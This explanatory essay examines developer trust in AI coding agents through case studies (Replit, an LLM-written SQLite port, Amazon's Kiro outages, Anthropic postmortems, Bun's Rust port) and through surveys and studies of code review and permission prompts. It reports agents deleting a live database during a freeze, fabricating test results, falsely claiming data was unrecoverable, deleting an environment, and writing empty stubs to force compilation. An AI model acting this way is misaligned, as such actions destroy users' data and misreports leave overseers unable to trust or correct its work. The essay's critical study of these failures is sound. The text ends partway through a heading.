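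In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs software that users describe. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, posted about the experiment as it went. He complained of overwritten code, lies and invented data, but according to Tom's Hardware, he still seemed positive at the end of the eighth day, partly because the agent responded well to ideas.

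On the ninth day, Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that the project was under a "code and action freeze" at the time. Evidently nothing on the platform enforced the freeze, because the agent could still delete the data.

The agent's reports made things worse. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, lists fabricated test results, fake data and a false claim that nobody could reverse the deletion. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got the data back, according to the blogger Vanlightly. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable records.

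Lemkin later said on a podcast that one database described 4,000 people who did not exist, according to Audience Intelligence's *Twelve days into the experiment*. Some retellings, including one in the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs, say that the agent invented them to hide the deletion. That can't be the full explanation, because Lemkin was already complaining about invented data before the deletion.

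When asked to explain itself, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" on seeing empty results from the database. Lemkin said, "It lied on purpose." Neither statement is good evidence of the cause. An agent's account of its own motives is only text that the model produced on request, whereas a log can show whether the agent ran a test.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, promised a refund and said the company had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. In his post, Masad also pointed out the design fault that let an agent working in development, where programmers try things out, delete data in production, the live system that customers use. Leo's Lightbulbs reports that Replit promised to block the agent's access to production. Such a barrier works even if the agent ignores its instructions,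 but it would not stop the agent from inventing test results.

Lemkin vowed never to trust Replit again, a distrust that went well beyond one agent. In a milder news report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, the greater concern was users who overestimate what agents can do. The report did not class the episode as a catastrophic software failure, because the data was recovered.

### A database 20,000 times slower than the original

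In early March 2026, a developer who posts as KatanaLarp argued that language models write code that looks reasonable rather than code that is correct. The evidence came from a version of SQLite, a widely used database program, that a language model had written in Rust. It compiled, passed all its tests, and could read and write SQLite's files. Its introductory page said other programs could use it in place of the original.

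KatanaLarp timed it against the C original. According to gu-log's *Your LLM Isn't Writing Correct Code* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, finding a row by its primary key (the value that identifies the row) took 20,171 times as long. At that ratio, a lookup that takes SQLite a tenth of a millisecond would take about two seconds.

A database can be this slow and still give the right answers. It normally keeps its keys in order, so it can go almost straight to the row it needs. If it reads the whole table instead, it returns the same row, and a test that checks only the answer will pass. The delay would also grow with the table, so a developer who tried it on ten rows would not notice the delay.

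The program fits the definition of plausible but wrong, though some people would call it correct but slow, because finding rows quickly is much of a database's job. Any new database would probably be slower than SQLite, which its developers have been tuning since 2000, but that doesn't explain a 20,000-fold difference.

This case damaged confidence in passing tests as a sign of finished work, though unlike the Replit case, it involved no reported outage or lost data. In a discussion of the essay on Brian Lovin's site, one developer wrote that generating code is fast, but that checking its assumptions, tests and correctness then takes several hours. Timing the new program against the one it was meant to replace was a simpler check, and it exposed the fault. A single program is weak evidence for a claim about language models in general.

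### Amazon's outages and the disputed role of AI

In mid-December 2025, a cost calculator used by customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, was down for 13 hours. Engineers had let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, according to four people familiar with the matter cited in *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026). Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to a *Financial Times* report quoted by The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter. Rebuilding an environment is a common way to clear a fault, and is harmless when nobody depends on that environment.

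Amazon disputed the explanation. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, making this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Both accounts can be true, because the agent chose to delete the environment and the permissions allowed it to.

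Amazon also disputed the scale of two December outages, describing them as "extremely limited", according to PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code*. One affected a single service in parts of mainland China, and the other apparently affected nothing visible to AWS customers.

Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop as its retail website* (Roytburg, 2026). One of them blocked checkout, account access and prices for six hours, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. A briefing note for a meeting about the outages mentioned a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The reference to AI was gone from the document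 by the time of the meeting, Fortune (2026) reports, citing CNBC.

Amazon said that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that faulty AI-written code was not the cause. In that incident, an engineer had acted on "inaccurate advice" that an agent took from an old wiki. If so, the engineer received a plausible answer based on the company's own documentation and had no easy way to tell that the documentation was out of date.

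According to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Amazon began requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on any AI-assisted change. Amazon called its review of the website's availability "part of normal business". The Pragmatic Engineer suggested that less experienced engineers may have trusted AI output too much, in which case a second opinion would make sense.

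The rule fits Amazon's own explanations less well. A senior engineer who reads a proposed change may not learn that the reasoning behind it came from an old page, and the remedy for the December outage was narrower permissions. Reviews also take up senior engineers' time, and PC Gamer points out that Amazon had laid off more than 30,000 employees since October 2025.

Trust was most clearly at stake among Amazon's own staff. Rosner-Uddin reports that the AWS outages led some of them to doubt the company's push to roll out coding assistants. Outsiders can't check how many incidents involved AI, because the only evidence is anonymous accounts, parts of an internal document and the company's denials.

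### Declines without a new release

Developers use a model through a service that sends each request to a server, adds instructions and decides how much of the earlier conversation to include. A company can change any of these steps without changing the model or its name. Anthropic published investigations of two periods when such changes made Claude's work worse.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, traced a decline in the quality of Claude's responses in August and early September to three overlapping bugs. One bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests across servers raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors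 into code.

The third bug affected how the service chose each token, the piece of text a model produces at each step. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes dropped the top one. An older workaround had been hiding this error, and Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A fault that affects few requests can reach many users because each user makes many requests. If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of going wrong, a user who sent 45 would have a 1 − 0.992<sup>45</sup>, or roughly 30%, chance of hitting the fault at least once. The real errors were less evenly spread because, once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's next ones were likely to go there too, so some people had a much worse experience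 than others.

Users noticed the decline before Anthropic detected it in tests. The company says its evaluations missed it partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Complaints were also an unreliable signal. The programmer Willison noted at the time, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, that claims of declining quality often turn out to be unfounded. Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations, which it would run continuously on the live service, and with tests for unexpected characters.

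Something similar happened the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, blamed three changes to its products:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code because long waits made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on April 7, after users said they preferred better answers.
- On March 26, it released a change meant to save money by deleting old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude kept working while losing track of why it had made earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
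- On April 16, it told Claude to keep final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more, and the text between commands to 25. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of evaluations later included one that dropped 3%. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

The March 26 change was itself plausible but wrong. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic later gave it the change along with the surrounding repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

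Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact version of Claude Code that customers get, to test every change to the tool's instructions on each model, and to introduce risky changes gradually. It also began giving its AI code reviewer access to more repositories.

Some users had gathered their own evidence by then. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in chipmaker AMD's AI group, published an audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files in early April, according to *Mystery solved*. Other users had assumed they were at fault, according to LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), which accuses Anthropic of silently degrading the tool for seven weeks. The word "silently" is only partly fair, because Anthropic had announced the lower reasoning setting inside the product.

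Fortune (2026) reported that users had cancelled subscriptions and complained of feeling "gaslit". One user welcomed the post-mortem but didn't believe that Anthropic had fixed everything. Anthropic had restored the old settings by then, but users who had spent weeks reporting a real problem also doubted what the company told them.

### Bun's move to Rust

The port of Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript software, was far larger than any of the changes above. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, supervised up to 64 copies of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 at once. The job would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

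Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he had an interest in the project succeeding. But outsiders could run the new program, and several did.

The purpose was to get rid of memory-management bugs. In Zig, programmers manage memory by hand, and Bun kept crashing or leaking memory because someone had released it too early, twice or never. In ordinary Rust code, the compiler rejects many of these mistakes or inserts the clean-up code itself.

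Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so the same tests worked on the old program and the new one. On one version of Linux, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million checks. The tests also predated the port, so the agents couldn't build their own misreadings into them. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and that they checked by hand that the tests were running.

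The old program also defined most of what the new one should do. Sumner asked for a mechanical translation, with one Rust file for each Zig file and as few changes in behaviour as possible, so a reviewer could compare the two side by side. Before the main run, Claude and Sumner wrote a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, then tried it on three of the 1,448 files.

One copy of Claude translated each file, and two others reviewed the result. The reviewers saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the change was wrong. In one case, the new code left a connection for another component to close later but released the connection's memory immediately, so the component would have used memory that had already been released. The code compiled and looked reasonable, but a reviewer caught the error.

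The agents also took shortcuts. When told to get everything to compile, Claude wrote empty stand-ins for some functions that wouldn't compile and added long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner added a rule that the reviewers must reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, rather than repairing the code by hand. A few hours later the problem had stopped.

The Rust version passed every test on all six supported platforms before Sumner merged it on May 14. Several more comparisons came before an official release. From June 17, Anthropic's Claude Code ran on the port, and Willison (2026) confirmed in July that an installed copy contained an unreleased version of Bun. Sumner's team also timed both versions, the check that had exposed the problem with the SQLite rewrite, and found the Rust version 2% to 5% faster.

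Prisma, an outside company, ran the same memory-leak script on the old version and the port. The old version's memory use passed 900 mebibytes after about 96 rounds, while the port's peaked at about 118 mebibytes over 4,096 rounds. Prisma then launched a test version of a hosting service on the port.

### Faults that turned up in Bun later

By July 8, the team knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the port, and had fixed them all. Many came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. This is a simplified version of one, first in Zig:

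```zig
assert(register(file) == expected);
```

and then in Rust:

```rust
debug_assert!(register(file) == expected);
```

Both lines register a file and check the result. In Zig, `register` runs in every build of the program. Rust removes the whole `debug_assert!` line from release builds, the versions that users get, so the file never gets registered there. This broke live updating of web pages in some projects, while debug builds worked normally.

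Another regression came from a temporary value that Claude set for a storage size. Claude wrote in a comment that the real value would come later, but the temporary one stayed in the code. It lowered the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

Bun (2026) announced the first stable release of the port, version 1.4, on August 20. The next version, Bun 1.4.1, fixed at least 14 faults listed in its release notes as regressions in 1.4.0. One could make a web request with a time limit of four seconds or less time out too early. The notes don't include a count of those caused by the port, and 1.4.0 also contained months of other changes. In November, a Japanese migration log, エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), described four places where existing projects broke after an upgrade. In one, a program written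 to read all its waiting data at once now got only the first piece.

Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, raises a more basic objection in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), asking why anyone should trust a test suite to catch errors in a million lines of new code when it had let so many bugs through in the old code. The 19 regressions show that the tests did miss errors. But a port needs less from its tests than a new program does, because they only have to reveal differences from the old behaviour. Many of the old bugs were also memory errors of a kind that Rust's compiler checks for, though about 4% of the new code was in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust relaxes some of its rules.

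Kelley also calls the code unreviewed. Two copies of Claude had reviewed every line and Sumner had read a lot of it, so the disagreement is partly about whether review by AI counts. Kelley "didn't think the technology was there" for such a port, but accepts that Sumner managed it. This concession is more telling because Kelley has a long-standing quarrel with Sumner.

Bun still lost some trust, for reasons that had little to do with wrong code. Just before the release, Piirainen complained in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that a version promised for July 7 still hadn't appeared in mid-August. Piirainen had moved all their development to Bun, but now saw over 5,000 open pull requests and a month in which one bot had made 15,800 commits and Sumner 790. Figures like these can make a user doubt that anyone still understands the code, even if it passes a large test suite.

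### What a case can establish

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen. Replit's agent deleted a live database, and Claude translated half a million lines of code into a program that companies went on to use. Cases can also show how a fault arises, such as when an assertion is left out of release builds, and suggest where to look for others.

Case reports can't show how often agents fail, because that requires knowing how many similar jobs went well. Nobody has counted the Replit users whose databases survived or the large ports that developers quietly abandoned. Reporters look for dramatic failures, and companies prefer to write about successes. Anthropic could say that one bug had affected 0.8% of requests only because it also had records of the unaffected requests.

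It is also hard to tell from one case what would have happened without the agent. An engineer at Amazon might have found the same old wiki page and followed its bad advice. Bun's port had the unusual advantages of a working original, a huge test suite and a supervisor who had written the first version, so its success is weak evidence of how an agent would do on a new program with few tests.

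## How trust changes with experience and with new releases

Jason Lemkin's break with Replit shows how one user reacted to one failure. The longest public record of developers' views in general is the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, which has included questions about AI tools since 2023. Surveys record only what developers say they believe, so researchers have used Anthropic's records of Claude Code sessions and the public history of code review on GitHub to study how far developers rely on agents.

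### Stated trust, 2023 to 2026

Use of AI tools has risen in every survey, but trust in the accuracy of their output has not. The figures for the first two years come from Stack Overflow's *Hype or not?* (2023) and its *2024 Developer Survey* (2024). For 2025, the share of respondents using AI comes from *A look back before we look forward* (2026), and the share who distrust its accuracy comes from *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025). The 2026 figure for use comes from *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), a summary by the training company Ardan Labs.

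| Survey | Use AI tools | View them favourably | Trust their accuracy | Distrust their accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 44% | 77% | 42% | |
| 2024 | 62% | 72% | 43% | 30% |
| 2025 | 79% | 60% | 29% or 31% | 46% |
| 2026 | 83% | 62% | new question | new question |

Stack Overflow has published different figures for trust in AI in 2025. *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives 29%, down from 40% in 2024, while the results page for *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) gives 31% for the same year. The 40% matches the share who "somewhat" trusted AI output in 2024 and leaves out the 2.7% who trusted it highly, so the 29% may leave out a similar group. By either figure, trust fell by more than ten points in a year when use rose by 17.

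The most common frustration in 2025, named by 45% of respondents, was AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite", and 66% said they were spending more time fixing such code. These sound like the plausible-but-wrong changes described earlier, although respondents could report only the errors they had found.

Average trust can also fall without anybody changing their mind, if new users trust AI less than existing users do. The 2024 trust figure seems to cover only people who used AI tools, since 37,302 people answered the question, roughly the number who said they used them. Out of every 100 developers, 62 used AI that year, and 27 of those trusted its output. If the same 27 still trusted it in 2025, and none of the 17 who had started using AI since then did, trust among users would be 27 out of 79, or 34%. Under that extreme assumption, new users would explain most of the fall. Answers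 from people who don't use AI could explain more of it, if the 2025 figure includes them.

In 2026 Stack Overflow replaced the old scale, which ran from "highly trust" to "highly distrust", with answers about when people trust AI. The most common answer, at 48.0%, was "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". Another 16.3% trusted it only for low-risk tasks, and the same share trusted it for many tasks but not for important decisions. 6.6% trusted it for important decisions too, and 12.3% did not trust it for most work.

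Stack Overflow adds up all the answers that involve some trust, gets just over 87%, and calls this a huge increase from 31%. The two figures come from different questions. A developer who checks everything and expects to find mistakes could have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and "when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without thinking any better of the tools. The 2026 answer also depends on the developer being right about what is easy to verify.

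The question about attitudes changed less, so it shows the trend better. Favourable views fell until 2025 and then levelled off. Unfavourable views rose from 6.4% in 2024 to 20.4% in 2025 and 21.5% in 2026. But the share of developers who were *very* favourable also rose, from 23.6% in 2024 to 31.6% in 2026, so developers seem more divided. The rise in the very favourable share may be partly because the next answer down changed from "favorable" to "somewhat favorable".

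These respondents are not a random sample. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that people choose to take part, and that the question about use changed in 2026 from AI tools in the "development process" to AI tools or agents at work. *Stack Overflow Survey* (Waters, 2026) notes that Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own channels, so its most engaged users are more likely to respond. The number of responses fell from over 49,000 in 2025 to 30,903 in 2026, and only 14,304 people answered the new question about trust. Stack Overflow also has a stake in the result, since it promotes itself as a human-verified alternative to AI answers.

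The surveys are more informative about which tasks developers hand over. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those developing with AI used it to generate code in areas they knew, and 61% used it to debug. Only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. This is the specificity that Lee and See describe, where reliance depends on the particular job rather than on AI in general. The pattern also makes sense given the risks, because developers can spot mistakes more easily in familiar code and undo them more easily before the code goes live.

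### How much freedom users give an agent

In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of millions of interactions with Claude Code and with its public API, which other companies' programs use to access Claude. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code act without asking permission (full auto-approval) in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work Claude does between one user message and the next.

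Users can give an agent more freedom and still interrupt it more often. A user who approves every action can stop a mistake by refusing permission and so has little need to interrupt, while one who has turned off permission requests has to watch the work and step in. Anthropic interprets the pattern as this kind of change in strategy. Not every interruption is a correction, though. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

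Anthropic describes the gradual rise in auto-approval as a sign of accumulating trust. It also says that Claude Code asked users to approve every action by default at the time, so some may simply have changed an inconvenient setting once they knew where to find it (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, reposted by The Greek Courier, 2026).

Another weakness of the comparison is that it covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the tool had probably left long before reaching 750 sessions, which may explain some of the difference between new and experienced users.

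Anthropic also measured how long Claude worked without stopping. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand turns went from over about 25 minutes in October 2025 to over about 45 minutes in January 2026. The increase was smooth, even though Anthropic released new models during those months. Anthropic argues that if users gave Claude more freedom only because the models had become more capable, the increase should have come in jumps at each release.

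A smooth curve is consistent with what Lee and See call low resolution, in which trust responds weakly to changes in capability. The curve would also be smooth if users took several weeks to learn what a new model could do, or switched to it at different times. Because it tracks only the longest turn in a thousand, it is weak evidence about everyday use.

Reliance did not always increase where the risk was lowest. On the public API, 87% of actions in simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some human oversight, compared with 67% in complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Developers with well-calibrated trust would normally check difficult work more, but a complex task can involve too many actions to follow individually, so people may check the result instead.

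Experience with a tool is also different from knowledge of the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used Claude to read the transcripts of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and rate how much each user seemed to know about the task. Claude typically took about five actions after a novice's prompt and about 12 after an expert's. Only 15% of novice sessions ended in what Anthropic calls verified success, which requires hard evidence such as passing tests or a commit. For users rated intermediate or higher, the figure was between 28% and 33%, after allowing for differences in the kind and value of the work.

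Experts may therefore be right to delegate more work to agents, because the same agent is more reliable when the person directing it can specify the job precisely. The evidence is limited, however, because Anthropic did not track what happened to the code. Claude also rated users' expertise partly on whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them, so a session that went badly could make the user look less expert.

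### Approving an action and approving code

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, so a classifier reviews actions that users previously had to approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change partly by noting that users approved 97% of permission prompts. The earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them.

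The approval rate alone can't establish that users are careless, because if 97% of the commands were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them. Measuring carelessness requires knowing which commands should have been refused.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task and knew that they were being evaluated but not on what. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in the session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

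That decline is good evidence of habit, because fifty harmless prompts do not make a dangerous command safer. The size of the problem is less certain, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic had a product decision to justify.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, a much higher share than for permission prompts. A user can compare a plan with what they want built, whereas a permission prompt usually concerns a routine command that they may not fully understand. However, a rejected plan might need only one change, so the 39% isn't a measure of distrust.

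Neither figure is about code. At a permission prompt, a developer decides whether the agent may do something now, while in a code review they decide whether the result is right. If an agent writes a median function that doesn't sort its input, saving the file is still safe, and a sensible user would allow it. Anthropic explains that auto mode allows edits inside the project without consulting the classifier, partly because developers can review them afterwards. A developer can let the agent do everything unsupervised and then read every line before merging, or approve each edit individually and merge the result without testing it.

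The new default also makes later figures harder to compare with earlier ones. Users previously had to turn the prompts off themselves, which was at least weak evidence of trust, but many will now work without prompts because they never changed the setting.

### Two studies of review on GitHub

Pull requests come closer to showing whether people accept agents' code. Two studies from 2026 used AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents submitted to GitHub projects, but reached different conclusions about what happens to reviewers.

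*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind SWE-ABS) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, mostly from GitHub Copilot, Devin, Codex and Cursor. The 11,429 reviews date from January to July 2025, before any of the agents' current models existed. The paper sorted the reviews into deciles by the reviewer's experience at the time. Approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews in the first decile to 42.4% in the last, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The remaining reviews only left comments, so a review without an approval was not necessarily a rejection.

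The approval rate changes most when the first tenth of reviewers' histories is compared with the last. When Yu and colleagues split each reviewer's history in half, the rate rose from 30.1% in the first half to 36.8% in the second. Approval rates rose for 52% of the reviewers, fell for 28% and stayed the same for the rest.

Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines per review, with the average falling from 1.01 to 0.79. Those whose approvals rose most tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues think reviewers were approving by reflex as their workload grew. The typical wait for a review increased from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but they attribute this mainly to longer queues rather than more time spent reading.

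The study tested other explanations. The pull requests did not get shorter, and reviewers did not become more lenient towards everyone. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' pull requests less often than human ones in the same projects, by 30.7% to 37.8%. By June, they approved the agents' pull requests about 10 percentage points more often, while approvals of human work had fallen.

Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of experience from that of time, because the agents might have improved during those months. For each reviewer, they fitted a statistical model of approval using the number of earlier reviews and the date, and found that experience mattered more. This is hard to establish because each reviewer's experience increases over time, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews.

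*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, October 2026) compared 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after they began working with agents, using 11 measures of coding, testing and reviewing. The control group was 228 developers from repositories with no agent activity.

The method is called difference-in-differences. It subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the group that adopted agents:

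$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{agents}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{control}}$$

Suppose comments per review fall from 1.0 to 0.8 among developers who adopt agents and from 1.2 to 1.0 among developers who don't. The estimated effect of agents is then −0.2 − (−0.2), or zero, although the drop among adopters alone would look like declining care.

Those numbers are invented, but Awan found a similar pattern. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after developers adopted agents. The same happened in the control repositories, so Awan attributes the decline to wider changes in software development. Coding effort stayed stable, and all three measures of testing improved slightly. The only large effect was on pull request descriptions, which became 76.8% longer. Awan counts this as better documentation by developers, although an agent can write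 a long description without extra effort from the developer.

The subtraction works only if both groups would have changed in the same way without agents, and if agents haven't affected the control group. Developers in the control repositories could have used AI tools that left no trace on GitHub, or reviewed code that a colleague had written with one. The comparison would then understate AI's effect on reviewing.

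The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they make different comparisons. Yu and colleagues ask whether reviewers treat agents' code differently as they see more of it, compared with human pull requests in the same projects. Awan asks whether adopting agents changes a developer's general habits, compared with developers in other projects. Reviewing could have become less strict everywhere while reviewers also became more accepting of agents' code in particular. But this does not explain why approvals of human work fell in one study's baseline while reviews became more permissive in the other's.

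### Why a rising approval rate is ambiguous

Even without that conflict, neither study could tell whether reviewers had good reason to approve more. Let *w* be the share of changes that are wrong, *f* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate. The share of all changes that a reviewer approves is then

$$A = (1-w)(1-r) + wf$$

GitHub's records contain *A* but none of the other three. Suppose a reviewer approves every correct change and a quarter of the wrong ones. If 40 of 100 changes are wrong, the reviewer approves the 60 correct ones and 10 wrong ones, 70 in all. The table shows two ways approvals could rise to 79.

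| Invented figures for 100 changes | At first | Better agent, same care | Same agent, less care |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong changes | 40 | 28 | 40 |
| False acceptance rate | 25% | 25% | 47.5% |
| Correct changes approved | 60 | 72 | 60 |
| Wrong changes approved | 10 | 7 | 19 |
| Total approved | 70 | 79 | 79 |

The approval rate is the same whether the agent improved or the reviewer stopped paying attention. If the agent improved, the reviewer's growing trust was justified and fewer errors reached the project, but if the reviewer stopped paying attention, almost twice as many did.

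The drop in comments doesn't prove that reviewers read less carefully. People mostly comment on problems, so an equally careful reviewer will write less when there are fewer problems. Yu and colleagues think the drop is too large for better code alone to explain, but they acknowledge that they have no measure of code quality and that all four agents received updates in 2025. Awan's control group can reveal a general trend in reviewing, but not whether the approved code was correct.

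Both explanations may also apply to the same reviewer, who could have good reason to relax a little but relax too much. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to find out which approved changes were wrong, perhaps by running strengthened tests on a sample from each period. Anthropic could draw a firmer conclusion about permission prompts because it had planted the dangerous command and knew the right answer.

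### What a run of clean checks can rule out

A developer deciding how far to trust an agent has much less data than these researchers. Suppose the developer thoroughly checks *n* of its changes and finds nothing wrong. If each change has an independent probability *p* of being wrong, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

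$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 60 clean checks, the bound on the error rate is about 5%. An agent that gets one change in 20 wrong would still produce 60 correct ones in a row almost 5% of the time. The real error rate may be far lower, but 60 checks are too few to show it.

| Clean checks | Upper bound on the error rate | Time needed at one check per working day |
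|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 26% | 2 weeks |
| 30 | 9.5% | 6 weeks |
| 60 | 4.9% | 12 weeks |
| 300 | 1.0% | 60 weeks |

A single error among the 60 would raise the bound to about 8%.

These figures assume that the check catches every error. If it catches only a share *s* of wrong changes, a clean run bounds only the rate of errors the check can detect, and the bound on the overall error rate becomes roughly 3/(*ns*). If the check catches half of wrong changes, roughly the share caught by the best agent-written test suites in *TestSuiteBench*, 60 clean results are still consistent with an error rate of 10%. A developer who only reads the agent's report and tries the main feature may catch a much smaller share.

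The changes a developer checks also have to be independent of each other and representative of the work the agent will be given. Ten changes that all follow from the same misreading are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Sixty correct changes to a website's layout are weak evidence that the agent can be trusted with payment code.

### How much evidence survives a new release

Twelve weeks is about as long as a release now lasts. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. A developer who started with Fable 5 and checked one change every working day would have reached 60 checks at about the time Fable 5.1 appeared. The same developer could have made about 40 checks of Fable 5.1 in the two months before Fable 5.2, for a bound of 7.5%. No Fable version has lasted long enough for one developer to reach a bound of 1% at that pace.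 A team of five that pooled its results could reach 60 checks in 12 working days, as long as its members gave the agent similar work.

The developer could ignore everything learned from the old model or assume that the new one is at least as good in every respect. A compromise is to count each old check as a fraction *a* of a new one:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = n_{\text{new}} + a \cdot n_{\text{old}}$$

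Suppose a developer has 60 clean checks of the old release and 20 of the new one. If the old checks count in full, there are effectively 80, and the bound is just under 4%. If they count for half, the bound is 6%, and if they count for nothing, it is about 15%. Most of what the developer believes about the new release therefore depends on *a*, a judgment about how similar the two models are.

That judgment should vary with the kind of error. If several successive models have handled a routine task correctly, the next one probably will too. Evidence about how an agent behaves when something it needs is missing goes out of date sooner. A developer who had learned from Claude Opus 4.8 to expect a warning about a missing file would have been too trusting in June, because the model behind Fable 5 invented missing material more often. An unchanged model name doesn't guarantee unchanged quality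 either, since Claude's work has twice deteriorated without a new release.

Bad experiences also go out of date. A developer who gave up on agents after a failure in early 2025 is judging them by models that are now several generations old. If that developer never tries a newer one, nothing will correct the impression, whereas excessive trust is tested whenever a wrong change causes visible trouble.

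Even a developer who tries each release will find it hard to tell from their own work how much it has improved. In the earlier invented example, the error rate among changes that looked right fell from 12.5% to 8.3% between releases. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard statistical test, a developer would need to check about 840 such changes from each release. Developers form impressions much sooner, based on what they can notice in a few days of use, such as speed, obvious failures and how clearly the agent writes.

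A developer can rebuild some of the evidence faster by keeping past tasks with known answers and testing each new release on them. Sixty such tasks might take an afternoon to run instead of 12 weeks to accumulate. The tasks have to stay out of public repositories so that later models aren't trained on the answers.

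## Experiments on how well people and AI reviewers catch wrong code

Unlike GitHub's approval records, an experiment can show how often reviewers accept wrong code. The researchers know in advance which code is wrong, so they can count false acceptances and false rejections. They can also vary one thing at a time, such as who the reviewer thinks wrote the code.

### What reviewers do when they think an AI wrote the code

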